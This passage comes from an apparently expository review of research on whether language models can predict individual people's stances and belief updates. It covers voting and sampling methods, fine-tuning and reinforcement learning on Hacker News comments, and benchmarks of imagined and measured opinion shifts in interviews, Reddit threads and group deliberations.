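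Voting can also reinforce errors in tasks other than predicting people. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B planned how to carry out various tasks. When a wrong plan won the vote, a separate run chose the same wrong plan in 24 of 25 tasks. The problem seems less severe in mathematics. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open-weight models 150 competition questions. The majority of 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and when it was wrong, the right answer was still among the samples in 43% of cases. When the majority of Gemini 3.7 Flash's samples was wrong on Stance-Bench, the right answer was among them in about 9% of cases, although that comes from four samples instead of 16.

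A plausible reason for the difference is that a mathematics question has the same answer whoever asks it, while people in the same Hacker News discussion hold different stances. A model that predicts a typical commenter's stance will produce much the same stance in each of four samples.

### Different candidates, poor choices

A developer can instead ask for several different answers at once. In Verbalized Sampling, the model proposes four responses and gives each a probability, and the most probable one becomes the prediction. This raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's coverage to 73.2%. But the model chose the right stance in only 34.8% of the covered cases (about 199 of 572), a problem Zhao and colleagues call selection failure. Its accuracy was therefore 25.5%, two points lower than when it answered once.

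Most of the rise in coverage came from naming more stances. Four different stances picked at random from a list of six would include the right one two thirds of the time, and a random choice among those four would then be right in a quarter of the covered cases. The model did somewhat better than chance at both steps.

The table gives the accuracy of each method that uses more computation without training. The number of calls is how many times the method runs the model for one prediction.

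| Method | Calls | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 27.5% | 24.5% | 26.9% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 1 | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 5 | 27.3% | 24.6% | 27.8% |
| AlphaCode-style consensus | 4 | 27.5% | 24.6% | 27.5% |
| PlanSearch | 6 | 21.3% | 23.3% | 22.4% |
| AlphaCodium | up to 5 | 26.4% | 21.5% | 23.8% |
| CodeT | 9 | 27.8% | 24.6% | 26.1% |

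No method beat a direct answer by as much as one percentage point on any model. On Gemini 3.7 Flash, CodeT made two more correct predictions out of 781 than a direct answer did, but used nine times as many calls. The larger Gemini model did worse than the small Qwen model on most rows, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at this task.

PlanSearch's low score on Gemini 3.7 Flash comes largely from its selection rule. The model lists observations about the user, then develops four hypotheses about what the user will argue, and the method selects the most frequent stance. But in 765 of the 781 cases the four stances were all different, so none was most frequent. The method breaks ties by taking the first candidate, which it did 774 times. The score is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the observations.

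*Large Language Monkeys (2024)* had found the same gap between producing an answer and recognizing it in tasks with a correct answer. As models generated more samples, the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising, but voting and other common ways of choosing among the samples stopped improving before 100 samples. Some of those tasks, however, allow an independent check. In Ma and Zhang's mathematics test, the models also wrote programs to calculate the answers. The programs' answer replaced the majority answer only when at least six of eight programs agreed. This corrected about 2.6 wrong answers per 100 questions and made no right answers wrong.

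CodeT was designed for programming, where it tests candidate programs by running them. Predicted comments can't be tested that way, so in the Stance-Bench version the model writes statements about what the user's comment should be like and checks its candidates against them. AlphaCodium similarly has the model draft a comment, list the properties it should have and revise it. In both cases the checks come from the model's own idea of the user, so if that idea is wrong, comments with the same mistake will tend to pass the checks. AlphaCodium's revisions lowered accuracy for all three models.

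Training a separate selector did not solve the problem either. In the LEVER method, the researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B to judge whether a candidate's stance was correct, then used it to choose among 16 candidates. Its macro F1 was 20.1, compared with 21.1 for a simple vote over the same candidates.

### Training on what users wrote

The most direct way to teach a model to predict users is to train it on what they wrote. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to reproduce real comments followed by their stance labels. Training reduced the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each next piece of text, from 4.35 to 2.51 on comments the model had not trained on. But the trained model predicted stances with only 19.5% accuracy, compared with 27.8% for the same model without the training. This drop was far larger than the gain in any comparison where a method helped.

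The researchers call this overfitting. The loss on comments outside the training set was lowest after one pass through the data and rose to 2.67 by the third, while the loss on the training comments kept falling, which is the usual sign that a model has begun to memorize its examples.

Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers kept the version of the model that predicted stances best on separate validation data, and in two of three runs this was the version from after the first pass, when the loss on unseen comments was at its lowest. So the model had become worse at predicting stances while it was still getting better at imitating comments. A likelier cause is that the training gives little weight to the stance. If a comment is 100 tokens long and its label is 5, more than 95% of what the model learns to predict is wording. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

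Some of the lost accuracy also comes from the fine-tuned model answering more often that the user's stance was not on the list. This is a valid label in the training data, but it is always wrong in the main test, which includes only users with a listed stance. Other losses come from responses that reached the length limit without naming a stance.

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found the same failure with the same model on other sites. Qwen3-8B predicted comments, reviews and messages by users of YouTube, Amazon, Reddit and other services, and a second language model scored how well each prediction matched the real response. The fine-tuned versions scored lowest. The version trained only to imitate responses averaged 6.5, compared with 9.5 without the extra training. It copied users' tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion.

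Wu and colleagues did better, averaging 13.2, by rewarding the model for correctly describing the user's stance, emotions and goals before writing the response. An assistant trained to imitate its user's writing might be just as misleading, because the user would recognize their own phrases and could find it harder to notice that the argument was not theirs.

Similarly, the models fine-tuned on survey answers, discussed earlier, learned patterns in the answers without getting better at telling people apart.

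### Rewarding the right stance

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of wording, because it can reward the model for the stance alone. Zhao and colleagues used a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each training example, Qwen3-8B wrote eight answers. An answer earned 1 for the right stance, 0 for a wrong one and −1 if it was unusable. The method then compares each answer's reward with the average of its group:

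$$\text{advantage of answer } i \;\propto\; r_i - \bar{r}$$

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so the training makes the right stance more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

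On 283 validation examples, average accuracy over three runs rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in the first 150 training steps, but only to 25.4% in the next 150. The researchers call this an early plateau. The total gain of four points is uncertain, since the three runs gained 1.8, 3.9 and 6.4 points, and with so few examples, chance can easily move a score by two or three points. On the main test, macro F1 rose from 20.6 before training to 21.4 after.

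Only 44.0% of the groups had any differences in reward to learn from in the first 50 steps, and 40.3% in the last 50. Nearly all the others were entirely wrong or entirely right. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, give the probability of such a unanimous group. If the model has a probability *p* of answering an example correctly and writes *G* answers, it is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

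If the model had a 25% chance of success on every example, only about 10% of groups would be unanimous with *G* = 8, but well over half were. The model's chance of success must vary greatly between examples, from close to zero for many users to close to one for some others. This is incorrect consensus again. When the model is wrong about a user, it tends to give a wrong stance every time, and rewarding the right stance has no effect if the model never produces it.

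Zhao and colleagues report that the training stalled while few groups were mixed, but they don't say that the shortage of mixed groups caused the stall. Ellison and colleagues found similar shares in mathematics and logic, where 37% to 53% of groups were mixed under ordinary GRPO. Choosing better training examples raised the share from 46% to 61% for one small model in mathematics, but improved its accuracy by only 1.8 points.

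Accuracy on 200 of Stance-Bench's own training examples also rose by only 2.0 to 3.5 points. The model had barely learned to predict the users it trained on, so the problem was not simply a failure to generalize to new ones. The run may have been too short, at 300 steps of eight examples each. Or the users' earlier comments may contain too little information about their next stance for training to help, whatever the reward.

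*DAPO (2025)*, a paper on an open-source training system, proposes discarding unanimous groups and continuing to sample until every group in the batch is mixed. This makes better use of each training step, but it would also discard examples from users the model always gets wrong, for whom a personalized assistant most needs to improve.

### Reading the user's comments one at a time

Zhao and colleagues then tried a method that leaves the language model unchanged. It scores every stance on the list, so the right one can't be missing, and it processes the user's earlier comments separately instead of in one long prompt. They describe it as a way to explore the failures and don't claim that it solves them.

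It starts with the model's ordinary prediction. For each stance *j*, the direct score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it after reading the discussion *X* and the user's history *H*:

$$B_j = \log \pi(j \mid X, H)$$

Next comes the evidence reader. It retrieves up to eight of the user's past comments on similar subjects. For each comment *i*, a language model estimates which stance its writer would take in the new discussion, which gives a probability *p*ᵢ(*j*) for each stance. The model can also answer that the comment reveals nothing about the question. The less probability it puts on that answer, the higher the comment's relevance weight *w*ᵢ. The evidence score is the weighted average of the log-probabilities:

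$$S_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i \log p_i(j)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The method then adds the two scores and turns the totals into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(aB_j + bS_j)}{\sum_k \exp(aB_k + bS_k)}$$

The coefficients *a* and *b* weight the model's own prediction and the user's comments. They are the only two numbers the researchers fitted to data.

Suppose there are two stances, and the direct prediction gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The user has written one relevant comment, with weight 0.8, that favours the second stance by 0.8 to 0.2, and one mostly irrelevant comment, with weight 0.2, that favours neither. Let *a* and *b* both be 1.

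| | Stance 1 | Stance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Relevant comment, weight 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Irrelevant comment, weight 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Evidence, exp(*S*) | 0.2^0.8 × 0.5^0.2 = 0.240 | 0.8^0.8 × 0.5^0.2 = 0.728 |
| Direct probability × evidence | 0.144 | 0.291 |
| Final probability | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The direct prediction favours stance 1 by 1.5 to 1, but the comments favour stance 2 by about 3 to 1, so the prediction switches to stance 2. With *a* at 1, it would switch for any *b* above about 0.37.

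The evidence score is an average, so it doesn't reflect the amount of evidence, even though a user who has argued for a position many times should be easier to predict than one who mentioned it in passing. Eight relevant comments that all point the same way produce the same score as one. If the only comment available is barely relevant, it still determines the whole score.

### Did the right user's comments matter?

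The combined method was the most accurate approach tested on Qwen3-8B, at 28.0%, though Universal Self-Consistency reached 27.8% without any fitting. Comparisons with variants of the combined method are more useful.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| User's comments, chosen by similarity | 28.0% | 21.8 |
| User's most recent comments | 27.9% | 22.3 |
| Same similar comments, placed in the ordinary prompt | 27.5% | 19.9 |
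| Another user's comments | 25.7% | 19.9 |
| None, direct scores only | 25.5% | 19.0 |
| User's similar comments only, no direct scores | 23.9% | 20.1 |

The row with another user's comments is a person-swap test. Macro F1 fell by 1.9 points when the evidence reader received a stranger's comments, which suggests that some of the improvement depended on having the right person's comments. But macro F1 was still 0.9 points higher than with no additional comments, about a third of the full gain. If that difference is real, part of the benefit may come from learning what Hacker News users in general think, just as strangers' records improved the population estimates described in the first section.

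The swap was also only partial, because the direct scores still used the right user's eight discussions in every row. The test therefore shows what the additional comments contributed, but not how much the whole prediction depended on the right person.

These results are inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9-point difference runs from −0.2 to 3.9. The interval for the 2.8-point gain over direct scores alone is 0.1 to 5.3, which just excludes zero. But the researchers had planned to test both differences, and running two tests makes a false positive more likely. After the Holm correction, a standard adjustment for this, neither difference was statistically significant.

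In another person-swap test, the researchers added a written profile of the user to a fine-tuned model's prompt. Macro F1 was 20.7 with the user's own profile and 19.2 with somebody else's, and the interval for this difference also included zero. Both results favour the right person, so a larger test might well confirm a small effect. (Other ways of learning from a user's history are the subject of a later section.)

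### Baselines, labels and silent readers

Zhao and colleagues don't report a baseline for Stance-Bench equivalent to the item mean. Such a baseline would predict the most common stance in a discussion for everyone in it. They have the data to test this rule, because they labelled an average of about eight users per discussion and could predict each user's stance from the others'. If around 30% of commenters typically share the most common stance, the rule would be more accurate than every method in the study. The methods can be compared with each other without this baseline, but it is needed to tell how much of the 28% reflects knowledge of the user.

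The labels are also uncertain. The researchers used generative AI to choose the questions and stances and then to label each person's stance. They recruited volunteer annotators and audited the labels, but do not report how often people agreed with the labels or with one another. *When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree* (Zhang, 2026) describes why agreement can be low. A person may accept climate science but oppose carbon taxes, and annotators who must choose one label for that person's view of climate change may weigh these views differently. Stance-Bench's longer lists of specific stances probably help, but each user still gets a single dominant stance.

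Wrong labels alone can't explain scores this low. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a perfect predictor would still score 80%. A more serious limit may be that people often agree with several of the listed stances but comment on only one. Which one they pick can depend on what they have just read or what annoyed them that day. There is no test-retest ceiling to show how much this matters, because people can't come to the same discussion fresh a second time.

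All the users also come from one website, where discussions are mostly about technology, and the models predicted each user's stance given that the user would comment. People who comment probably have stronger opinions on the question than people who read the discussion without commenting. An assistant has to serve those readers too, and Stance-Bench has no labels for them.

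## How one person's belief changes after new information

In the studies described so far, a model predicted a stance at a single point in time. A change in stance is harder to predict, because two people with the same stance can respond differently to the same news. A sample interview in *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) shows why. The participant opposed taller apartment buildings in their neighbourhood, mainly because they expected poorer residents to bring crime. The study's questionnaire asks people to imagine that new buildings have cut rents by 10–15%.

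To predict this participant's response, a model needs their starting stance, since someone who already gives the lowest rating can't go lower. It also needs the reason for that stance, which is crime, and how much they value cheaper rent. In the interview, the participant accepts that rents would probably fall but thinks safety matters more. Someone who opposed the buildings because they doubted rents would fall could start from the same rating and change their mind completely.

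Inconsistent answers add to the difficulty. A stance shift is the difference between two answers, and both contain noise. If σ² is the noise variance of one answer and the noise on the two occasions is independent, then

$$\text{variance of measured shifts} = \text{variance of real shifts} + 2\sigma^2$$

Based on Ahn and colleagues' figures, the variance of the noise in a single answer (σ²) is about 263 on a scale from 0 to 100. Even if nobody's view had changed, the differences between people's two answers would have had a standard deviation of about 23 points. People who answer twice within a few minutes probably remember their first answer, which reduces this noise but may also encourage them to repeat it.

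### Predicting that nobody moves

When most people keep their stance, a model can score well by predicting no change for everyone. Suppose ten people rate a proposal from 1 to 5, read an argument and rate it again. Seven give the same rating, two go up by one point and one goes down by two. One predictor predicts no change for anyone. Another predicts one-point shifts for the three who move, all in the right direction, and for four who don't. The first gets seven of the new ratings exactly right and the second gets five, even though the first misses every change.

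| Predictor | Exactly right | Average error | Individual-level accuracy | Movers with the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change for anybody | 7 of 10 | 0.4 | 90.0% | 0 of 3 |
| One-point shifts for seven people | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 3 of 3 |

The second predictor gets the direction of every change in belief right, but it scores lower on accuracy because it also predicts changes for four people whose beliefs stayed the same.

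More generally, suppose that a share *m* of people move by one point. A model predicts the correct shift for a share *h* of them, predicts an unnecessary one-point shift for a share *f* of everyone else, and otherwise predicts no change. Its average error is *m*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *m*)*f*, while the error from predicting no change is *m*. The model does better only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-m}{m}$$

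If 30% of people change their belief, a model is more accurate than a baseline that predicts no change for anyone only if it is more than 2.3 times as likely to predict a change for someone who changes as for someone who doesn't. If 10% change, it has to be more than nine times as likely. Like the item mean, this baseline is useful only for comparison, since an assistant can't use it to work out which argument would change its user's mind.

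### Interviews on healthcare, surveillance and zoning

*HugAgent* first appeared in October 2025, and the results here come from a later revision. Li and colleagues recruited more than 120 people online and kept 54 after removing those whose interviews were too short, repetitive or thin. Participants rated their support for universal healthcare, public surveillance cameras or denser housing from 1 to 10, and rated how much various reasons influenced them from 1 to 5. They then gave new ratings for several imagined scenarios. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasoning.

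In the belief-state task, the models read a person's interview and predicted whether that person thought a particular factor increased or decreased support for the policy. In the belief-update task, they predicted the person's stance in a new scenario and how much weight the person would give to several reasons.

In one example, surveillance footage is kept for only two days and checked only after a problem. The participant's stance was 8 out of 10, and they rated privacy 4 out of 5 as a reason and freedom 1. A model that predicted 8 for the stance but 4 for freedom would get the stance right but overestimate how much freedom mattered to the participant.

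An update prediction counts as correct if it is within two points on the 10-point scale or one point on the 5-point scale. The average error below covers both kinds of rating, converted to a 5-point scale. The top row, the test-retest ceiling, shows how well 13 participants reproduced their own answers after 14 days.

| Predictor | Belief state, correct | Belief update, correct | Belief update, average error |
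|---|---|---|---|
| Same people, 14 days later | 84.8% | 85.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 76.0% | 68.6% | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 76.4% | 67.6% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning (2025) | 73.4% | 67.1% | 1.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 75.4% | 64.9% | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 74.7% | 63.1% | 1.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 77.2% | 58.8% | 1.40 |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% | 2.54 |
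| Random guesses | 51.9% | 43.1% | 1.88 |

In predicting belief state, the best models came within 7 to 9 points of the ceiling, and the small Qwen model did as well as any. In predicting belief update, the gap was at least 17 points. This gap remained clear when Li and colleagues recalculated the scores with different samples of the participants, although 13 people is a small sample for estimating a ceiling.

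Several models predicted updates barely better than a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, but the table's row for that baseline is unreliable. If 58.2% of its predictions are within one point, its average error on a 5-point scale can't be as high as the 2.54 reported.

Li and colleagues don't report a no-change baseline, the score a model would get by repeating each participant's earlier stance. This baseline could be strong, because repeating the old stance would count as correct for anyone whose stance moved by two points or less. The models could have used this strategy, since they received participants' earlier survey answers along with the interview. When only exact matches counted, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68.6% to 27.4%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 35.7%.

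The scenarios are also hypothetical. Participants said what they would think if rents fell, and people can be wrong about how they would react. The task therefore tests whether a model can predict how people expect their own views to change.

### Wrong size, wrong reason or wrong direction

Li and colleagues divide errors about direction into change-detection errors, which are mistakes about whether a stance changed at all, and direction-inference errors, which are mistakes about which way it changed. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time about whether a stance changed. When a person's stance changed and GPT-4o predicted a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time. The retested participants scored 80.0% and 96.7% on the same two measures.

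The published "directional accuracy" combines the scores for detecting a change (weighted 0.3) and predicting its direction (weighted 0.7), which gives GPT-4o 77.0% on healthcare. This makes the predictions look better than they were. A prediction that is wrong about whether the stance changed is also wrong about the shift, so at most 49.4% of GPT-4o's predictions correctly said "up", "down" or "no change". Under the same formula, a model that always predicts no change would score at most 30%, even if nobody's stance changed.

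Li and colleagues conclude that models are "change-averse", meaning that they too often predict that people will keep their stance. The detection scores don't establish this, because they count missing a shift and predicting one that didn't happen as the same error. The scores also seem to come from few cases, since most of the percentages are consistent with totals of 47 predictions on healthcare, 24 on surveillance and 21 on zoning. Gaps of a few points between models therefore mean little.

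The models mispredicted people's reasons more often than their stances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was within the tolerance on 75.1% of stances and 67.4% of reason ratings, and Qwen2.5 32B was within it on 72.3% and 54.8%. A more lenient rule for stances doesn't explain the gap, because chance alone would put 52% of reason predictions and 44% of stance predictions within the tolerance if answers and guesses were both spread evenly over the scale.

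When the models correctly predicted that a person's belief would shift, they usually got the direction right. But they were often wrong about whether it would shift, by how much and for what reasons. For one participant, GPT-4o's directional accuracy was 92.5%, but only 42.1% of its predicted ratings were within the tolerance.

### The right person, but the wrong topic

Li and colleagues also ran a person-swap test, in which they gave the model another participant's interview on the same topic. In a separate test, they gave it the right person's interview on a different topic. The results below are for GPT-4o.

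| Information about the person | Belief state, correct | Belief update, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Own interview, same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Own interview, another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Another person's interview, same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |

GPT-4o did no better with a stranger's interview than with demographics, so its improvement depended on having the right person's interview. This effect was much clearer than in most of the person-swap tests described earlier. For Qwen2.5 32B, however, a stranger's interview produced about a third of the gain on belief state and almost a quarter of the gain on updates.

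An interview with the person being predicted lost most of its value when the topic changed. This fits Ahn and colleagues' finding that most of what is stable in a person's answers is specific to particular questions. A long conversation with a user about healthcare may therefore barely help an assistant predict how that user would respond to news about housing.

More conversation on the same topic didn't necessarily improve predictions. Using the full interview instead of five answers raised belief-state accuracy by about 5 points, though that estimate is uncertain, and changed belief-update accuracy by less than 1 point. In a test on surveillance with 23 participants and the Qwen-Plus model, removing the first seven answers lowered accuracy sharply, but replacing the later ones with unrelated questions about the weather didn't lower it. People often gave their decisive reasons early, and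 the rest of the interview added little that the model could use.

### Measured shifts after reading comments

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (July 2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues measured actual rather than imagined changes in belief. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated their agreement with a statement on a 5-point scale, read three Reddit comments about it and rated it again. Each person did this for universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

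Six models then predicted each person's second rating. Their prompt included the same three comments and the person's actual starting stance, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores. In the table, the average difference is the human rating minus the predicted one.

| Model | Average error, in points | Individual-level accuracy | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (2025) | 0.64 | 83.9% | −0.02 |
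| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.68 | 83.1% | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 0.73 | 81.8% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 0.74 | 81.5% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 Mini (2025) | 0.82 | 79.5% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.90 | 77.4% | 0.12 |

Only Llama's predictions were significantly too low or too high on average. GPT-5 Mini's overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so it had the smallest average difference despite having the second-largest error. None of the models reproduced the full distribution of final stances. Most predicted too many neutral answers and too few strong ones.

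The models also predicted stance changes more often than people made them, but the predicted changes were usually smaller. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) similarly reports that models shown other people's opinions change their answers more easily than humans do. These findings seem to contradict *HugAgent*, where models tended to underpredict change. The task may explain the difference, since a prompt that presents three persuasive comments and asks for a new rating may suggest that the rating should change. Pohl and colleagues suspect something similar but didn't test it.

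Because people often keep their original ratings, it is important here too to compare the models with a baseline that predicts no change, but Pohl and colleagues don't report one. Its average error would equal the average size of the human shifts. They give the standard deviation of those sizes as 0.87 points, which isn't enough to determine the average. If about 60% of ratings stayed the same, the baseline's error could be about 0.6, lower than any model's, but if 45% did, it could be nearly 0.8, higher than the errors of four models.

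The wording of a statement about basic income changed how far Gemini 3 Flash predicted people's support would fall, but made no significant difference to how far it actually fell. When the statement was that everyone should receive a basic income, the model predicted an average fall of 0.54 points, and participants' support fell by 0.43. When the statement was that there should be no basic income, the model predicted a fall of only 0.05, and participants' support fell by 0.36.

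The models couldn't identify which comments had convinced people. Each participant ranked the three comments they had read, and these rankings had close to zero correlation with each of the six models' rankings. People disagreed about which comments were convincing, but each model ranked them in much the same way for everybody. The models made a general judgement of each comment instead of predicting how much weight a particular person would give it.

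### Predicting the starting point

Pohl and colleagues also had the models predict people's starting stances from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic. All six models failed to reproduce the distribution of people's actual stances and again predicted too few strong opinions. When the models then predicted final stances from these predicted starting stances, every model's average prediction was significantly too high or too low.

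This matters for simulations in which artificial people exchange views over several rounds, because each round starts from the stances predicted in the previous one. It also gives an assistant good reason to find out its user's current stance before predicting how that stance will change.

Removing demographics, personality or both from the prompt had no consistent effect in the three models Pohl and colleagues tested this way. But they judged this by the average difference, which can hide changes in individual errors. Their analysis of who changed their mind provides stronger evidence. Apart from one employment category, no demographic or personality trait clearly predicted people's shifts, but some traits did predict the models' shifts, such as agreeableness for Claude Opus 4.6 and ethnicity for GPT-5.2. These links suggest that models can stereotype how people change their minds as well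 as what they think, though a few could be due to chance, given the number of traits and models.

### Which arguments change people's minds

In August 2026, Chen, Chen and Li tested how well language models predict whether a single argument changes a person's view (*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*). They used an existing collection of posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The researchers paired each of 3,016 replies that had directly earned a delta with a reply to the same post that had not. Eight models then played the role of the poster and judged separately whether each reply had changed the poster's view.

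The models' only information about the person was the person's starting stance and reasons, in the person's own words. They had to estimate from this how much the new argument would influence the person.

The models agreed only slightly with the real posters. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini (2024) to 0.178 for GPT-5.5 (2026), so the models were right about 54% to 59% of the time. By design, half of the replies had succeeded, so predicting no change every time would have been right 50% of the time. On the forum itself, where most replies presumably fail, that same guess would be right much more often.

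The labels are imperfect because a poster might be persuaded without awarding a delta, or might change their mind only after further discussion. But the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, which suggests that they judge persuasiveness in similar ways. Taking a majority vote among several models would therefore probably not improve the predictions much.

Chen, Chen and Li compared the features that predicted real persuasion with those that predicted the models' judgements. Longer replies and replies with links did better on both measures. The two differed most clearly on new material. Replies whose words overlapped less with the original post were more likely to persuade people, but the models were less likely to judge them persuasive. Confidently worded replies were also more likely to persuade people, but confident wording made no detectable difference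 to the models' judgements.

The models also overrated appeals to credibility, such as the writer's experience or expertise. Replies that combined these appeals with logic and emotion persuaded 57.1% of people and persuaded the models 65.9% of the time on average. Purely emotional replies persuaded 41.7% of people but persuaded the models only 24.3% of the time, though only about 1% of all replies (roughly 60) were of this kind.

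According to the paper's abstract, models also favour formatting such as bullet points, but the evidence that they differ from people in this is weak. The estimated effect of formatting was almost the same for models and people. It was statistically significant only for models, and the analysis of models pooled eight sets of judgements.

Changing the model's role had a much larger effect than any of these features. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025), playing the poster, accepted 84% of the successful replies but also 75% of the unsuccessful ones. When the researchers asked it to judge the replies as an outside observer, it predicted that the poster would accept only 24% and 17%. All eight models judged fewer replies persuasive as observers. But Gemini's overall error rate barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.8%, so the new role did not make it better at telling which arguments had worked.

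## How stances move in conversation and deliberation

In a conversation, each reply depends on the one before it. If a model makes one simulated person slightly too agreeable, the next person has less to argue against, and the error can grow. Members of a simulated group may also end up with more similar views than members of a real group would, which no single prediction reveals and which can happen even if the average error about each member is small.

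For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded real discussions in which both kinds of error can be measured. They put 2,788 people in the US into 697 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 contested statements, such as "Angels are real". Participants first rated their agreement privately from 1 to 6 and explained their rating. In each of three rounds, they then wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes with a different member of the group. At the end, they privately rated their agreement again.

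The researchers built a digital twin of each participant by prompting a model with the person's demographics, starting stance, reasons and first post, then compared the twin with the participant. In the easier of two tests, the model read the real conversation so far and wrote the person's next message. In the harder one, the twins talked to one another, so any mistakes became part of the conversation. The results below come from the harder test.

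### Individual errors and group errors

Chuang and colleagues calculate two errors for individuals. Single-opinion error is the average distance between the twin's stance and the person's. Update error compares their stance shifts:

$$\text{update error} = \text{mean of } \left|(x'_{\text{twin}} - x_{\text{twin}}) - (x'_{\text{person}} - x_{\text{person}})\right|$$

Here *x* is the stance before the discussion and *x*′ the stance after it. The twin starts from the person's own stance, so the starting values cancel and the update error is just the error in the final stance. The researchers report that models with a low single-opinion error also have a low update error, but this follows largely from the definitions.

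Convergence error is measured for the whole group. It compares how much the standard deviation of the four stances changes from before to after the discussion in the simulated group and in the real one. This can give a very different result. Suppose that four people hold stances of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the discussion changes nobody's mind.

| | Final stances | Average individual error | Standard deviation | Change in standard deviation |
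|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 1, 2, 5, 6 | – | 2.06 | 0 |
| Predictor A | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | −0.56 |
| Predictor B | 2, 1, 6, 5 | 1.0 | 2.06 | 0 |

Predictor A's error on individuals is half of predictor B's, but it wrongly predicts that the group moved closer together. Predicting a moderate stance is safe when a person's stance is uncertain, but if a model does this for everyone, the group appears to reach agreement.

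The next table gives results for private stances in groups the models had not seen in training. Each cell shows the figure before and after fine-tuning on other groups' conversations. Among people, the standard deviation fell by 0.096 on average.

| Model | Error in individual stances, points | Average change in standard deviation | Convergence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1.81 → 0.98 | −0.345 → −0.062 | 0.80 → 0.56 |
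| Qwen3.5 4B (2026) | 1.53 → 1.15 | −0.579 → −0.080 | 0.81 → 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024) | 1.47 → 1.25 | −0.476 → −0.222 | 0.77 → 0.69 |

Before fine-tuning, all three models showed excess convergence, meaning that their groups moved closer together than real groups did. Mistral had the smallest individual error, but its groups converged about five times as much as real ones. Llama had the largest individual error and the least convergence. Even though the prompt included each person's starting stance, Llama's predictions were hardly better than random guesses, which would miss by 1.5 to 2.5 points depending on the real answers.

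A language model rated the stances in most of the analysis, but the excess was not an artefact of its ratings. It also appeared in 20 groups whose stances human annotators rated, where the standard deviation of private stances fell by 0.11 among people and by 0.33 among Llama's twins.

### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning brought Llama's and Qwen's average convergence close to the human figure. It also raised Llama's individual-level accuracy from 63.9% to 80.5%. In one discussion, a participant was certain that news organizations do a poor job of reporting on the government. After a conversation about fact-checking and transparency, the twin from the original Llama ended up certain that they do a good job. The fine-tuned twin kept the participant's original stance.

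The improvement carried over to new topics, where Llama's individual error fell from 1.82 to 1.04 points. But the researchers chose which version of each fine-tuned model to keep by its loss on examples from the test groups, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

On Stance-Bench, the Hacker News test, by contrast, fine-tuning on users' comments made stance predictions worse. A likely reason for the difference is that the prompts in DEBATE include the person's starting stance on the same statement, so a model can improve just by learning that people tend to stay near where they started. Chuang and colleagues also fitted a DeGroot model, in which each person's new stance is a weighted average of their own previous stance and a partner's. In the best fit for private stances, the person's own previous stance had 92% of the weight in each round. A baseline that predicts no change would therefore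 probably do well, but Chuang and colleagues don't report one.

Even the fine-tuned models failed to predict which groups would converge. Their convergence errors for individual groups, between 0.56 and 0.69, are several times larger than the average human change of 0.096. Some of this error is unavoidable, because one inconsistent rating in a group of four can noticeably change the standard deviation. But a model can predict the right amount of convergence overall while assigning it to the wrong groups, much as the models in earlier sections assigned the right answers to the wrong people.

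### Changing sides without hearing anyone

Chuang and colleagues suggest that the twins converge too much because they respond too strongly to their partners. People tended to move towards their first partner's stance, and the original Llama's twins did so more strongly. But twins could show this pattern without responding to anyone. If a twin at 1 and a twin at 6 both drift towards the middle on their own, each also moves towards the other.

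Researchers can separate drift from influence by having each simulated person go through the discussion alone. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, using Korean personas and six models, five from 2026 and GPT-4.1 mini from 2025. They also put the simulated people in rooms of six to discuss a policy question, with three starting on each side. Between 35% and 50% changed sides over three rounds.

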